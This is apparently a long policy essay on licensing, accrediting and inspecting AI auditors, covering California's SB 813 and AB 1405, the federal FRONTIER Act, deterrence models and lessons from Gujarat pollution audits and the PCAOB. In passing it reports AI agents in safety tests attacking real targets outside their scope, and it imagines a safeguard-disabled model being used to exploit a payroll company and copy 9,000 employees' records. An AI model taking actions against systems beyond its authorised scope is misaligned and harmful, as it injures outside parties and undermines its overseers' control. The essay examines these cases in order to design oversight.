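An auditor's licence is conditional permission to do audit work that the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration mainly by how much work the government does beforehand. Officials normally examine an applicant in some depth before granting a licence. Registration is closer to filling in a form and mostly tells the government who is active. The names don't always match this distinction, though. American pesticide makers have to "register" their products, but officials weigh each product's costs and benefits before approving it.

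A certificate confirms that a person or organisation has met a standard. Those without one can still do the work, though customers may prefer someone who has one. An accreditation body usually checks the organisations that test people or issue certificates. A government can turn certification or accreditation into a licence by forbidding anyone without it to practise.

Licences for auditors are separate from licences for developers, which permit a company to train or release a model. Most of the published argument about "AI licensing" concerns developers, including the proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman made to the US Senate in 2023. A country could license either group without licensing the other.

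Legislators also have to decide which tests require a licence. It seems much better to require one only for privileged access, such as access to a model's internals or to a version with its safeguards off, than for every outside test. If every outside test required a licence, a student who published a jailbreak would be breaking the law, and a government could silence critics by refusing to license them.

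### The parts of a complete scheme

The scheme described here combines ideas from several proposals with some additions, and no existing law contains all of it.

The licensing body issues a licence to the auditing firm and a personal permit to each employee who will handle sensitive access. Both come in classes, so a firm can qualify to review a developer's documents without qualifying to run cyberattack tests. Applicants prove their skill in practical tests, which might involve auditing a practice model or keeping an AI agent inside a test network.

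The security requirements depend on what information the firm keeps. A firm that works only in developers' secure rooms mainly has to control what its staff write down. A firm that stores transcripts of dangerous tests on its own machines has to be able to withstand a serious break-in attempt, and the licensing body can check this by arranging one.

The firm may use its access only to answer the questions in the audit's written scope and to follow up on anything suspicious it finds. It may not train its own models on confidential material, reuse the material for another client or use it to trade shares. It must log every session with an unprotected model and delete its copies of confidential material by a set date unless the licensing body needs them.

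A firm that discovers a breach has 72 hours to tell the licensing body, the developer and any outsiders at risk. (AISI took six days to inform OpenAI after stopping its runaway cyber test, which would have missed this deadline.) The firm must also report any grave danger it finds in the model, whatever its contract with the developer says.

Compulsory insurance compensates outsiders whom an audit firm harms by accident, and it gives the insurer a reason to check the firm's security. It would help much less if a model's weights were stolen, because a leading model is probably worth more than any insurer would cover.

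Inspectors can visit an audit firm without notice and compare its logs with the developer's. If they find a problem, the licensing body can order a fix, impose a fine, suspend the licence or revoke it. Because a suspension is temporary, the body can impose one within hours on partial evidence. Revocation can put a firm out of business, so it should require a hearing and allow an appeal.

#### An imagined breach

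A developer has switched off its new model's cyber safeguards so that a licensed firm can test whether the model can find unknown flaws in software. One Friday night, an engineer at the firm uses the same access to search a payroll company's software for flaws, hoping to claim a reward for reporting one. The model finds a flaw and copies 9,000 employees' records to confirm that the flaw can be exploited.

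On Saturday the developer's monitoring flags a target outside the agreed scope. The developer cuts off the engineer's account and calls the firm, which reports the breach to the licensing body on Sunday and warns the payroll company. The licensing body suspends the engineer's permit the same day and restricts the firm to supervised work. The firm's insurer pays the payroll company's costs, though a policy might well exclude deliberate acts.

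Two weeks later, inspectors find that four engineers had been sharing one login and that a manager had ignored an earlier alert, so the firm is partly to blame. After a hearing, the engineer loses her permit for five years. The firm pays a fine and loses its licence to test unprotected models until it passes a new security examination, but it can still review documents. Prosecutors may also charge the engineer, because the licence doesn't replace criminal law.

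Suppose the firm had been about to publish a damaging report on the same model. The developer would have a genuine breach to complain about and a strong reason to want the firm gone. The licensing body can restrict the firm's access but still let it publish what it had already found, with a note about the breach. It can also ask another auditor to recheck the engineer's results. Without a licensing body, the developer would probably have made these decisions itself.

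The scheme worked here because the developer's logs recorded what the engineer did. If she had memorised a training method and described it to a friend at a rival company, nobody would have had anything to report.

### Accreditation and regulatory markets

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, an international standard already in use, sets rules for organisations that certify AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI). It builds on an older standard for certifiers in every industry, which requires them to protect clients' confidential information through enforceable agreements and to have insurance or reserves. National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers comply. Auditors do not need this accreditation to audit a model. An accredited certifier has shown that it can assess a company's management, but not that it can handle model weights or contain a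 dangerous agent.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditing. It would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so an auditor could qualify in information security without being an expert in biological weapons. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting oversight board, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. They would give auditors legal protection for good-faith work, but only if they follow established best practice. This condition would give accreditation some of the force of a licence, since an auditor who broke the rules would lose the protection.

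*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes licensing private companies to regulate AI developers. The government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete, and each designs its own rules and tests to meet the targets, whereas an auditor checks a developer against someone else's standard. Because developers could shop for the most lenient regulator, the government monitors the regulators and can withdraw the licence of one whose clients miss the targets.

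This works much better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But suppose the clients of a lax AI regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careful one have a 0.1% chance. The lax regulator would have about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the careful one. A clean decade therefore multiplies the odds that a regulator is careful by only about 1.1. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods as well as their results, which removes much of the idea's appeal.

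### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The March 2025 version of the first, SB 813, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. The final law dropped the immunity and instead makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

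As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Applicants must set out their qualifications and methods. They may charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a designation that take into account conflicts of interest, false statements and "lapses in cybersecurity". The designation is closer to a certificate than to a licence, because developers don't have to hire an IVO and auditors can work without the title.

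The second law, AB 1405, looks more like a licence. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. A firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the client in the subject being audited. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but it must first give notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

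But under AB 1405, the state doesn't test applicants' competence before it registers them. Applicants submit their contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure. By Guha and colleagues' distinction between registration and licensing, AB 1405 is therefore mostly registration, with a few conditions typical of a licence.

The final text of AB 1405 also does not prohibit auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, although an earlier draft did, according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026). It does require auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years. The agency could add a confidentiality rule later, using its power to set standards of professional conduct. Until then, registered auditors will have to store sensitive evidence without a duty under this law to protect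 it, though accountants are also bound by their own profession's confidentiality rules.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CIO Dive, called the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require the assessments. Ohio's House Bill 628 would create an actual licence for IVOs, according to the Ohio Senate's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*. The bill had not got through a House committee by February 2026.

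### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete licensing proposal is a federal bill, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. By early September, it had not advanced beyond two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs. A developer would have to retain one if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan covering its methods, how it will keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

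The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

The bill gives six grounds for revoking a licence:

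- The IVO's plan was misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- It lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified did not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. (The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer failed to carry out adequate fixes it recommended.)
- Its methods became obsolete.
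- It broke its other duties under the bill's section on verification.

A licence would also limit the restrictions that developers can place on an auditor. Restrictions on a licensed IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill separately requires a wider group of developers to have a yearly compliance audit, which an auditor can do without a licence. In those audits, developers may forbid the auditor to take notes or remove materials.

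The bill has few provisions for an IVO that misuses information it sees during an audit. The developer sets the confidentiality terms, and the Under Secretary can revoke the licence if the misuse also breaks one of the IVO's statutory duties. The section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations by developers, but none for IVOs. Under the same section, IVOs must keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. It sets no security standard for storing them, though the regulations could.

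The immunity clause is a further problem because it might protect an IVO that is careless with security. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The sponsors presumably want to protect honest auditors from ruinous lawsuits. But suppose an IVO carelessly leaks a model's weights, and criminals use them for a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage and injures nobody. The developer could probably still sue over its stolen secrets, but the IVO could plausibly claim immunity from the victims' lawsuits. A court might reject that claim, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by the developer's conduct. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding security breaches from the immunity.

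The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in this area. As worded, it would probably leave both Californian laws in place, since AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything.

| Measure | Status | Does an auditor need it to work? | Rules on misuse of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Published standard | No | General confidentiality duties, through an older standard |
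| Accreditation programme of Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | No, unless a law or customer requires it | Accreditation can be withdrawn; details still open |
| Regulatory markets | Proposal | Yes | Little, since it is mainly about the quality of regulation |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, criteria due by 2028 | No | Agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when suspending |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, binding from 2029 | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law | None specific to access |
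| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Yes, for assessments of the largest developers | Developer's own terms, and possible loss of the licence |

### Deterrence and the shortage of auditors

The first premise of the case for licensing is that auditors will behave better if they have a valuable permission to lose. Suppose the licence earns a firm a yearly profit of $\pi$, and the firm discounts the future at a rate $r$, which makes the licence worth about $\pi/r$. If the licensing body detects misuse with probability $q$ and then revokes the licence with probability $k$, a firm that cares only about money will resist any temptation worth less than

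$$q\,k\,\frac{\pi}{r}.$$

If a firm makes $2 million a year from its licence and discounts future income at 10%, the licence is worth $20 million to it. If the licensing body catches a quarter of all misuse and always revokes the licence when it does, the expected loss from misuse is $5 million, which outweighs any smaller gain. That should stop a firm from reusing confidential material to win a small contract, but it might not stop one from selling a training secret to a rival that would pay $50 million. The most valuable secrets therefore still need technical protection and criminal penalties.

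The threat of revocation is also weaker if there are too few auditors. With only four licensed firms, revoking one licence removes a quarter of the field and leaves that firm's clients without an auditor. If this leads the body to revoke in only half of proven cases, the threshold falls to $2.5 million. Licensing more firms would make revocation easier, but competition would reduce each firm's profits. If profits halved, the threshold would still be $2.5 million even if the body revoked in every proven case. Fines and partial suspensions are a better answer, because the body can use them without losing an auditor.

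Individuals need a separate deterrent. An engineer who can earn as much at a technology company loses little if her audit firm closes, and little more if she loses her own permit. The permit would matter more if developers checked the register before hiring people for sensitive jobs.

Much of the harm that auditors do is accidental, and here the premise holds up better. A firm with a $20 million licence should be willing to spend up to $200,000 to cut its chance of losing the licence by one percentage point. AISI and Irregular both tightened their controls after the accidents of July 2026 without a licensing body telling them to, but only after their agents had attacked real targets. Entry requirements could have forced them to take some of those precautions earlier. (Whether a national licensing body would have any power over a government institute like AISI is another matter.)

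The shortage of auditors would also affect when the FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO takes effect. For the largest developers, that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If no firm qualifies, the duty never begins, and if only one does, every developer above the threshold has to use it. The bill eases the shortage somewhat by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who take on the same duties while the IVO stays fully responsible. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for the same reason.

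### Testing competence without settled methods

A licensing body must also be able to tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one. Guha and colleagues argue that licensing standards work best when they reflect how people use a technology, as crash tests imitate common accidents. This is hard for general-purpose AI models, which have no single use and which developers change often. Their argument is about licensing models, but it applies almost as well to auditors, because an examiner who doesn't know the right way to test a model for deception can't easily grade an applicant's attempt. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to AB 1405, calling the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal.

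The FRONTIER Act asks too much of auditors who apply for a licence. It treats risk mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody has an agreed way to calculate either for a frontier model. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assesses pass this test. No honest applicant could qualify if "ensure" were read literally, because an auditor can't ensure what a developer does. Officials would have to read the word loosely, and applicants would have little idea of the real standard until they saw who got a licence.

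Supporters reply that the law shouldn't prescribe a method while the science is changing so fast. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes IVOs, praises the bill because it licenses competing organisations and lets them improve their methods. This reasonably addresses the danger of outdated rules, but it doesn't explain how an official should choose between two applicants with incompatible, unvalidated methods.

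A licensing body could start with skills it already knows how to test. An examiner can check whether an applicant keeps its computers secure, contains a capable agent, interprets a small sample correctly and reports the limits of its evidence. The licence would certify that the auditor is careful and honest about what it doesn't know, without implying that the auditor can find every dangerous flaw. Guha and colleagues also suggest "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. An equivalent for auditors would be a provisional licence, under which a new firm works alongside an experienced one for its first few audits.

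### Barriers to entry

Entry tests keep out some bad auditors, but also good ones who can't afford them. Guha and colleagues write that licensing in other fields has often raised costs and protected established firms. A 2015 White House report found that it reduces employment in the licensed occupations, and some studies suggest that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller gains in quality. Guha and colleagues also cite an account of how licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, drove African Americans out of those trades. However, studies of previously unregulated health occupations found that licensing improved the quality of service.

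AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy its reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, while other auditors have to meet the new rules directly. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it gives an advantage to a profession whose training has little to do with tasks such as testing a model for sabotage.

Developers have also objected to their own costs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a critic of what it called the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

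Currently, a handful of developers invite the evaluators they prefer. A licence with published criteria and a right of appeal could be easier for a newcomer to get than an invitation from OpenAI. But under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would still choose its IVO from those with licences, so a strict newcomer could get a licence and never find a client.

Some of Guha and colleagues' other objections are much weaker for auditors than for developers. Guha and colleagues warn that the number of models needing a licence could overwhelm the regulator, and that developers could avoid the rules by building models secretly or abroad. But there are far fewer auditors than models, and an auditor can't examine a company's internal records in secret, because the company has to let it in. If the law requires developers to check an auditor's licence, developers will do much of the enforcement.

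The barriers would probably do least harm if legislators kept the licence narrow. Black-box tests and reviews of public documents carry little risk of a leak, so they don't need a licence. A demanding licence is easier to justify for audits that use unprotected models or enough internal data to rebuild the weights.

### Enforcement and capture

Licensing also assumes that somebody will enforce the terms. Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough technical experts to set criteria, review applications and revoke licences. The FRONTIER Act would test this quickly, because it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue both the rules for licensing IVOs and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. California's agency, by contrast, has more than a year to write criteria for a voluntary title.

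A licensing body that lacks expertise has to get it elsewhere, usually from the industry it oversees, and may come to share that industry's interests, which critics call capture. SB 813 requires working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, and leaves the rules for forming them to regulations. Panel members may have the same ties to applicants as the people who run an approved list.

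Auditors, like developers, could capture the licensing body, and both groups might be content with a short list of undemanding auditors. The FRONTIER Act has one modest safeguard against this. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, what keeps others out and whether the licensed ones are really independent. The office could recommend changes but not make them.

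Splitting the licensing powers among several bodies would do more. One body could set the examination, another could grade applicants without knowing who they are, and a court or tribunal could hear appeals. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general receive the assessment reports, so federal officials wouldn't be the only ones able to spot a negligent auditor. But under the bill's section on verification, the states could only take developers to court, and the Under Secretary alone would decide whether the auditor kept its licence.

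## Auditing the auditors: incentives, inspection and evidence from other industries

A licensing body can remove bad auditors only if it can identify them, so somebody has to inspect the auditors' work. But inspectors may also be careless, biased or open to bribes, so they seem to need inspectors of their own, and so on without end.

### Who checks the inspectors?

This regress argument is not decisive, because checks can help even when the checkers are imperfect. In an earlier example, an auditor who depended on the developer passed 28% of unsafe models. If an inspector redoes the audits and catches half of those mistakes, 14% get through. A second inspector who catches half of the rest cuts that to 7%. These figures assume that each checker misses different things, but an inspector who uses the auditor's method will mostly repeat the auditor's mistakes.

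Redoing every audit would be expensive, but an inspector can check a random sample. If each layer re-examines a fifth of the cases that the layer below it examined, at the same cost per case, even an endless chain of inspectors costs only

$$1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + \dots = 1.25$$

times as much as the original audits. A sample catches fewer mistakes directly. It works mainly as a deterrent, because the auditor doesn't know which cases the inspector will pick.

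An inspector can check an auditor's work without being more honest than the auditor, as long as the two have different incentives. An auditor who hopes for another contract from OpenAI has a reason to pass OpenAI's model. An inspector on a fixed public salary has no such reason, though one who hopes to join an audit firm later may be lenient with that firm.

Auditors can also check each other. If they publish their methods, rivals will have the means and a commercial reason to look for mistakes, and the audited company will look too. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a study of people who audit algorithms, quotes a journalist who gives the target of each audit the method, data and code, because correcting any errors the target finds makes the results stronger.

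But a company only looks for errors that make it seem worse than it is, and it has no reason to reveal that an auditor missed a fault. Outsiders might want to reveal it, but they can't see the evidence in a frontier AI audit. Publication and rivalry therefore protect much better against false alarms than against false passes. To catch false passes, an inspector needs access to at least some of the confidential material, which adds another person who could leak it.

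### How often to check

A back-check is a second, independent audit of the same work, made to test the first auditor. Suppose an auditor would gain $b$ by passing a model that it knows it should fail, perhaps through further contracts. Let $q$ be the chance of a back-check, $d$ the chance that the back-check exposes the lie, and $L$ what the auditor then loses, which might include its licence. An auditor that cares only about money stays honest if

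$$q\,d\,L > b.$$

Suppose a false pass is worth $200,000 to an auditor, who would lose $2 million if caught, and a back-check exposes a lie half the time. The chance of a back-check must then exceed 20% to make lying unprofitable on average.

A large penalty, or the threat of losing a well-paid job, does little to deter misconduct if nobody checks, because its effect is multiplied by the chance of being caught. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

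In AI audits, $d$ is probably the weakest term, because the back-checker may miss the fault too, or may find it but be unable to show that the first auditor knew about it. If a back-check had only a 10% chance of exposing the lie, then in this example checking every audit would just break even, and with a lower chance no amount of checking would be enough.

An inspector could avoid the problem of proof by punishing auditors for everything they miss, but that would also punish honest auditors. Let $f$ be the chance that a back-check condemns an honest one. Honesty no longer avoids the whole penalty, so the condition becomes

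$$q\,(d-f)\,L > b.$$

If one back-check in ten wrongly finds an honest auditor at fault, the share of audits that must be back-checked rises from 20% to 25%. At that rate, an honest auditor will lose an average of $50,000 per audit to false accusations, and will either charge more or leave the field.

Delayed back-checks also weaken the deterrent, because an auditor can lose its licence only once. Suppose the back-check rate is 25% and there are no false accusations. A single lie earns $200,000 and has an expected cost of $250,000, so it isn't profitable. But if the auditor can lie in five audits before any results come back, it earns $1 million. The chance that at least one of the five lies is detected is about 49%, so the expected loss is about $970,000. Back-checks should follow soon after the audit, or the penalty should grow with the number of lies.

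### Paying for vigilance

Governments could also reward good auditors instead of only punishing bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models two ways to do this when a government can't tell good auditors from bad ones beforehand. With "adversarial incentives", the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. With "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor a fee, but takes the fee back from auditors who miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

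In the model, each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. Investing costs it 1 unit of profit and, in the main version, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. An auditor that doesn't invest catches nobody. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe development risks a disaster but is faster, and the first company to finish wins a large prize. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

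The model is evolutionary because its 50 auditors and 50 companies occasionally try a new strategy and tend to copy peers who are doing better. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the system spends in each combination of strategies in the long run.

The following table applies their formulas to a bounty or fee of 1.2 units, the size they use in most of their examples. Each figure is an auditor's average profit.

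| What the companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable fee, good auditor | Refundable fee, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row matters most. A good auditor deters companies from cutting corners, so it has nobody to catch and never earns a bounty. It then stops investing in its auditing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. With the refundable fee, a good auditor earns money for deterring companies, and a poor one loses its fee when it misses an unsafe company.

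The comparison is a little unfair to bounties, because a bounty of 1.2 units wouldn't cover the cost of good methods even if every company were unsafe. A bigger bounty would fix the result in the middle row but not the top one, where auditors have no unsafe companies to catch and so can't earn it. Combining the two schemes didn't help either. Good auditing survived when bounties made up a tenth of the incentive but collapsed when they made up a fifth.

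Under the refundable fee, poor auditors earn more than good ones when every company is safe, so auditors can grow complacent and some unsafe behaviour returns.

The model's biggest assumption is that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. Suppose it finds out only with probability $m$. Facing companies that adapt to it, a poor auditor then expects to keep $(1-m)g$ of a fee $g$, while a good one earns $g - 1$. Investing pays only if

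$$m\,g > 1.$$

With a fee of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83% of the failures. If it discovers half, the fee has to exceed 2. This is the same incentive condition as earlier, where the temptation is now the money saved by using poor methods and the penalty is the fee.

Even with vigilant incentives, somebody still has to find out what the auditors missed. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need a strong capacity of their own to monitor AI companies. Waiting for accidents to reveal these failures would be a poor substitute where an accident might be a catastrophe.

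The scheme also benefits from the assumptions that companies can see how good their auditor is, have to use one and can't bribe it, and that auditors don't compete for clients. The incentives worked less well with about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and few companies build frontier models. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the warning about bounties seems sound, and it applies to reputation too. An auditor that wins prestige and future work only by exposing failures has little reason to stay vigilant over a developer that behaves well because of the audits.

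### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the debate about AI audits has neglected research on other kinds of audit. In other fields, auditors have often lost their independence because the audited company chose, paid or employed them. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules contained several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit,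 while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
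- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
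| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors apparently invented readings that were just good enough to pass. The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed one. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the drop.

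Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one about honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for some of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

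The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. Its harshest measures were issuing a closure notice and cutting off a plant's utilities. It took them in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. So only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The researchers estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

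#### Which part worked?

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all the changes. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and back-checks alone would do little. If auditors were paid more without back-checks, they could keep the extra money and audit as before. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

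There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing is consistent with an effect of the new pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. Under the old system, firms also began to report more accurately just after a back-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

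#### What might not carry over to AI

The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology as the auditors, typically ten days later. AI auditors have no comparable way to measure whether a model schemes against its developer, so two honest teams could easily disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker might lead auditors to guess what the back-checker will say.

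The markets also differ greatly in size. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI's programme has four assessors with different specialities. Random assignment could send Goodfire's specialists to review a company's governance, which would make the audit worse. An AI auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

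The back-checks lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. This seems at least as likely in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and most of them know each other.

Central payment probably transfers best to AI auditing, because it doesn't require anyone to measure an auditor's accuracy. A fund that all frontier developers pay into could hire the auditors, even if there are too few auditors to assign at random. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the developers.

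### Accounting after Enron

Financial auditing has a much longer record, but the evidence is harder to interpret. After accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, restricted what other services auditors could sell to their audit clients and made them disclose more about those services.

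These reforms addressed some conflicts of interest but left the main one in place, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt it. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency was likely to have more business at stake.

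The board must inspect audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors mainly review the auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat repeated the measurements. Reviewing files is a good way to find missing work, but it may not reveal a carefully invented result.

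People in the field tend to believe that the inspections work. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* says they have "been credited with improving audit quality", and the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, makes the same claim in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on PCAOB Strategic Priorities*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because the board has an interest in its inspections being seen to work, and auditing could have improved for other reasons after the scandals. There is also no obvious comparison group like the one in Gujarat, since the board oversees every auditor of American listed companies. Comparing inspected firms with similar foreign firms that the board's inspectors couldn't reach would be more informative.

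The board's own results don't settle the question either. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better results for the six largest firms in August, which could mean better audits or gentler inspections. If 20% of audits have a serious fault and inspectors find 80% of the faults, they report faults in 16% of audits. If they start to miss half of what they used to find, the figure falls to 8% even though the audits are no better.

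CLS Blue Sky Blog argued in September that the inspectors may be under pressure from the board or the SEC to overlook problems at the largest firms. The excellent results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

#### The board in 2026

The board still exists, but its new leaders are changing how it works. Logothetis became chairman in February after a 40-year career at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects (Bramwell, 2026, *Logothetis ‘Deeply Honored’ to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). He knows from experience how inspections look to a firm, and he spent his career among the people he now supervises.

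The chair of the US audit board wants inspectors to use each audit firm's internal assessments to find risky clients, and says this could lead to more inspections of individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to the worst audits, but a firm could also hide a bad audit by rating it low-risk, so some inspections should stay random.

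The PCAOB's new inspections will focus on audit firms' quality-control systems. They will use a standard that the board considered loosening in June because parts of it had cost more than expected (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). In August the board said it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

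Enforcement continues. Penalties in auditing cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but were still above the average of the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In November 2026 the board created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It's too early to tell whether the board is becoming weaker or only more selective, but its priorities have changed considerably within a year of a change in leadership. The priorities of a similar body for AI could change just as quickly.

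### A supervisor for AI auditors

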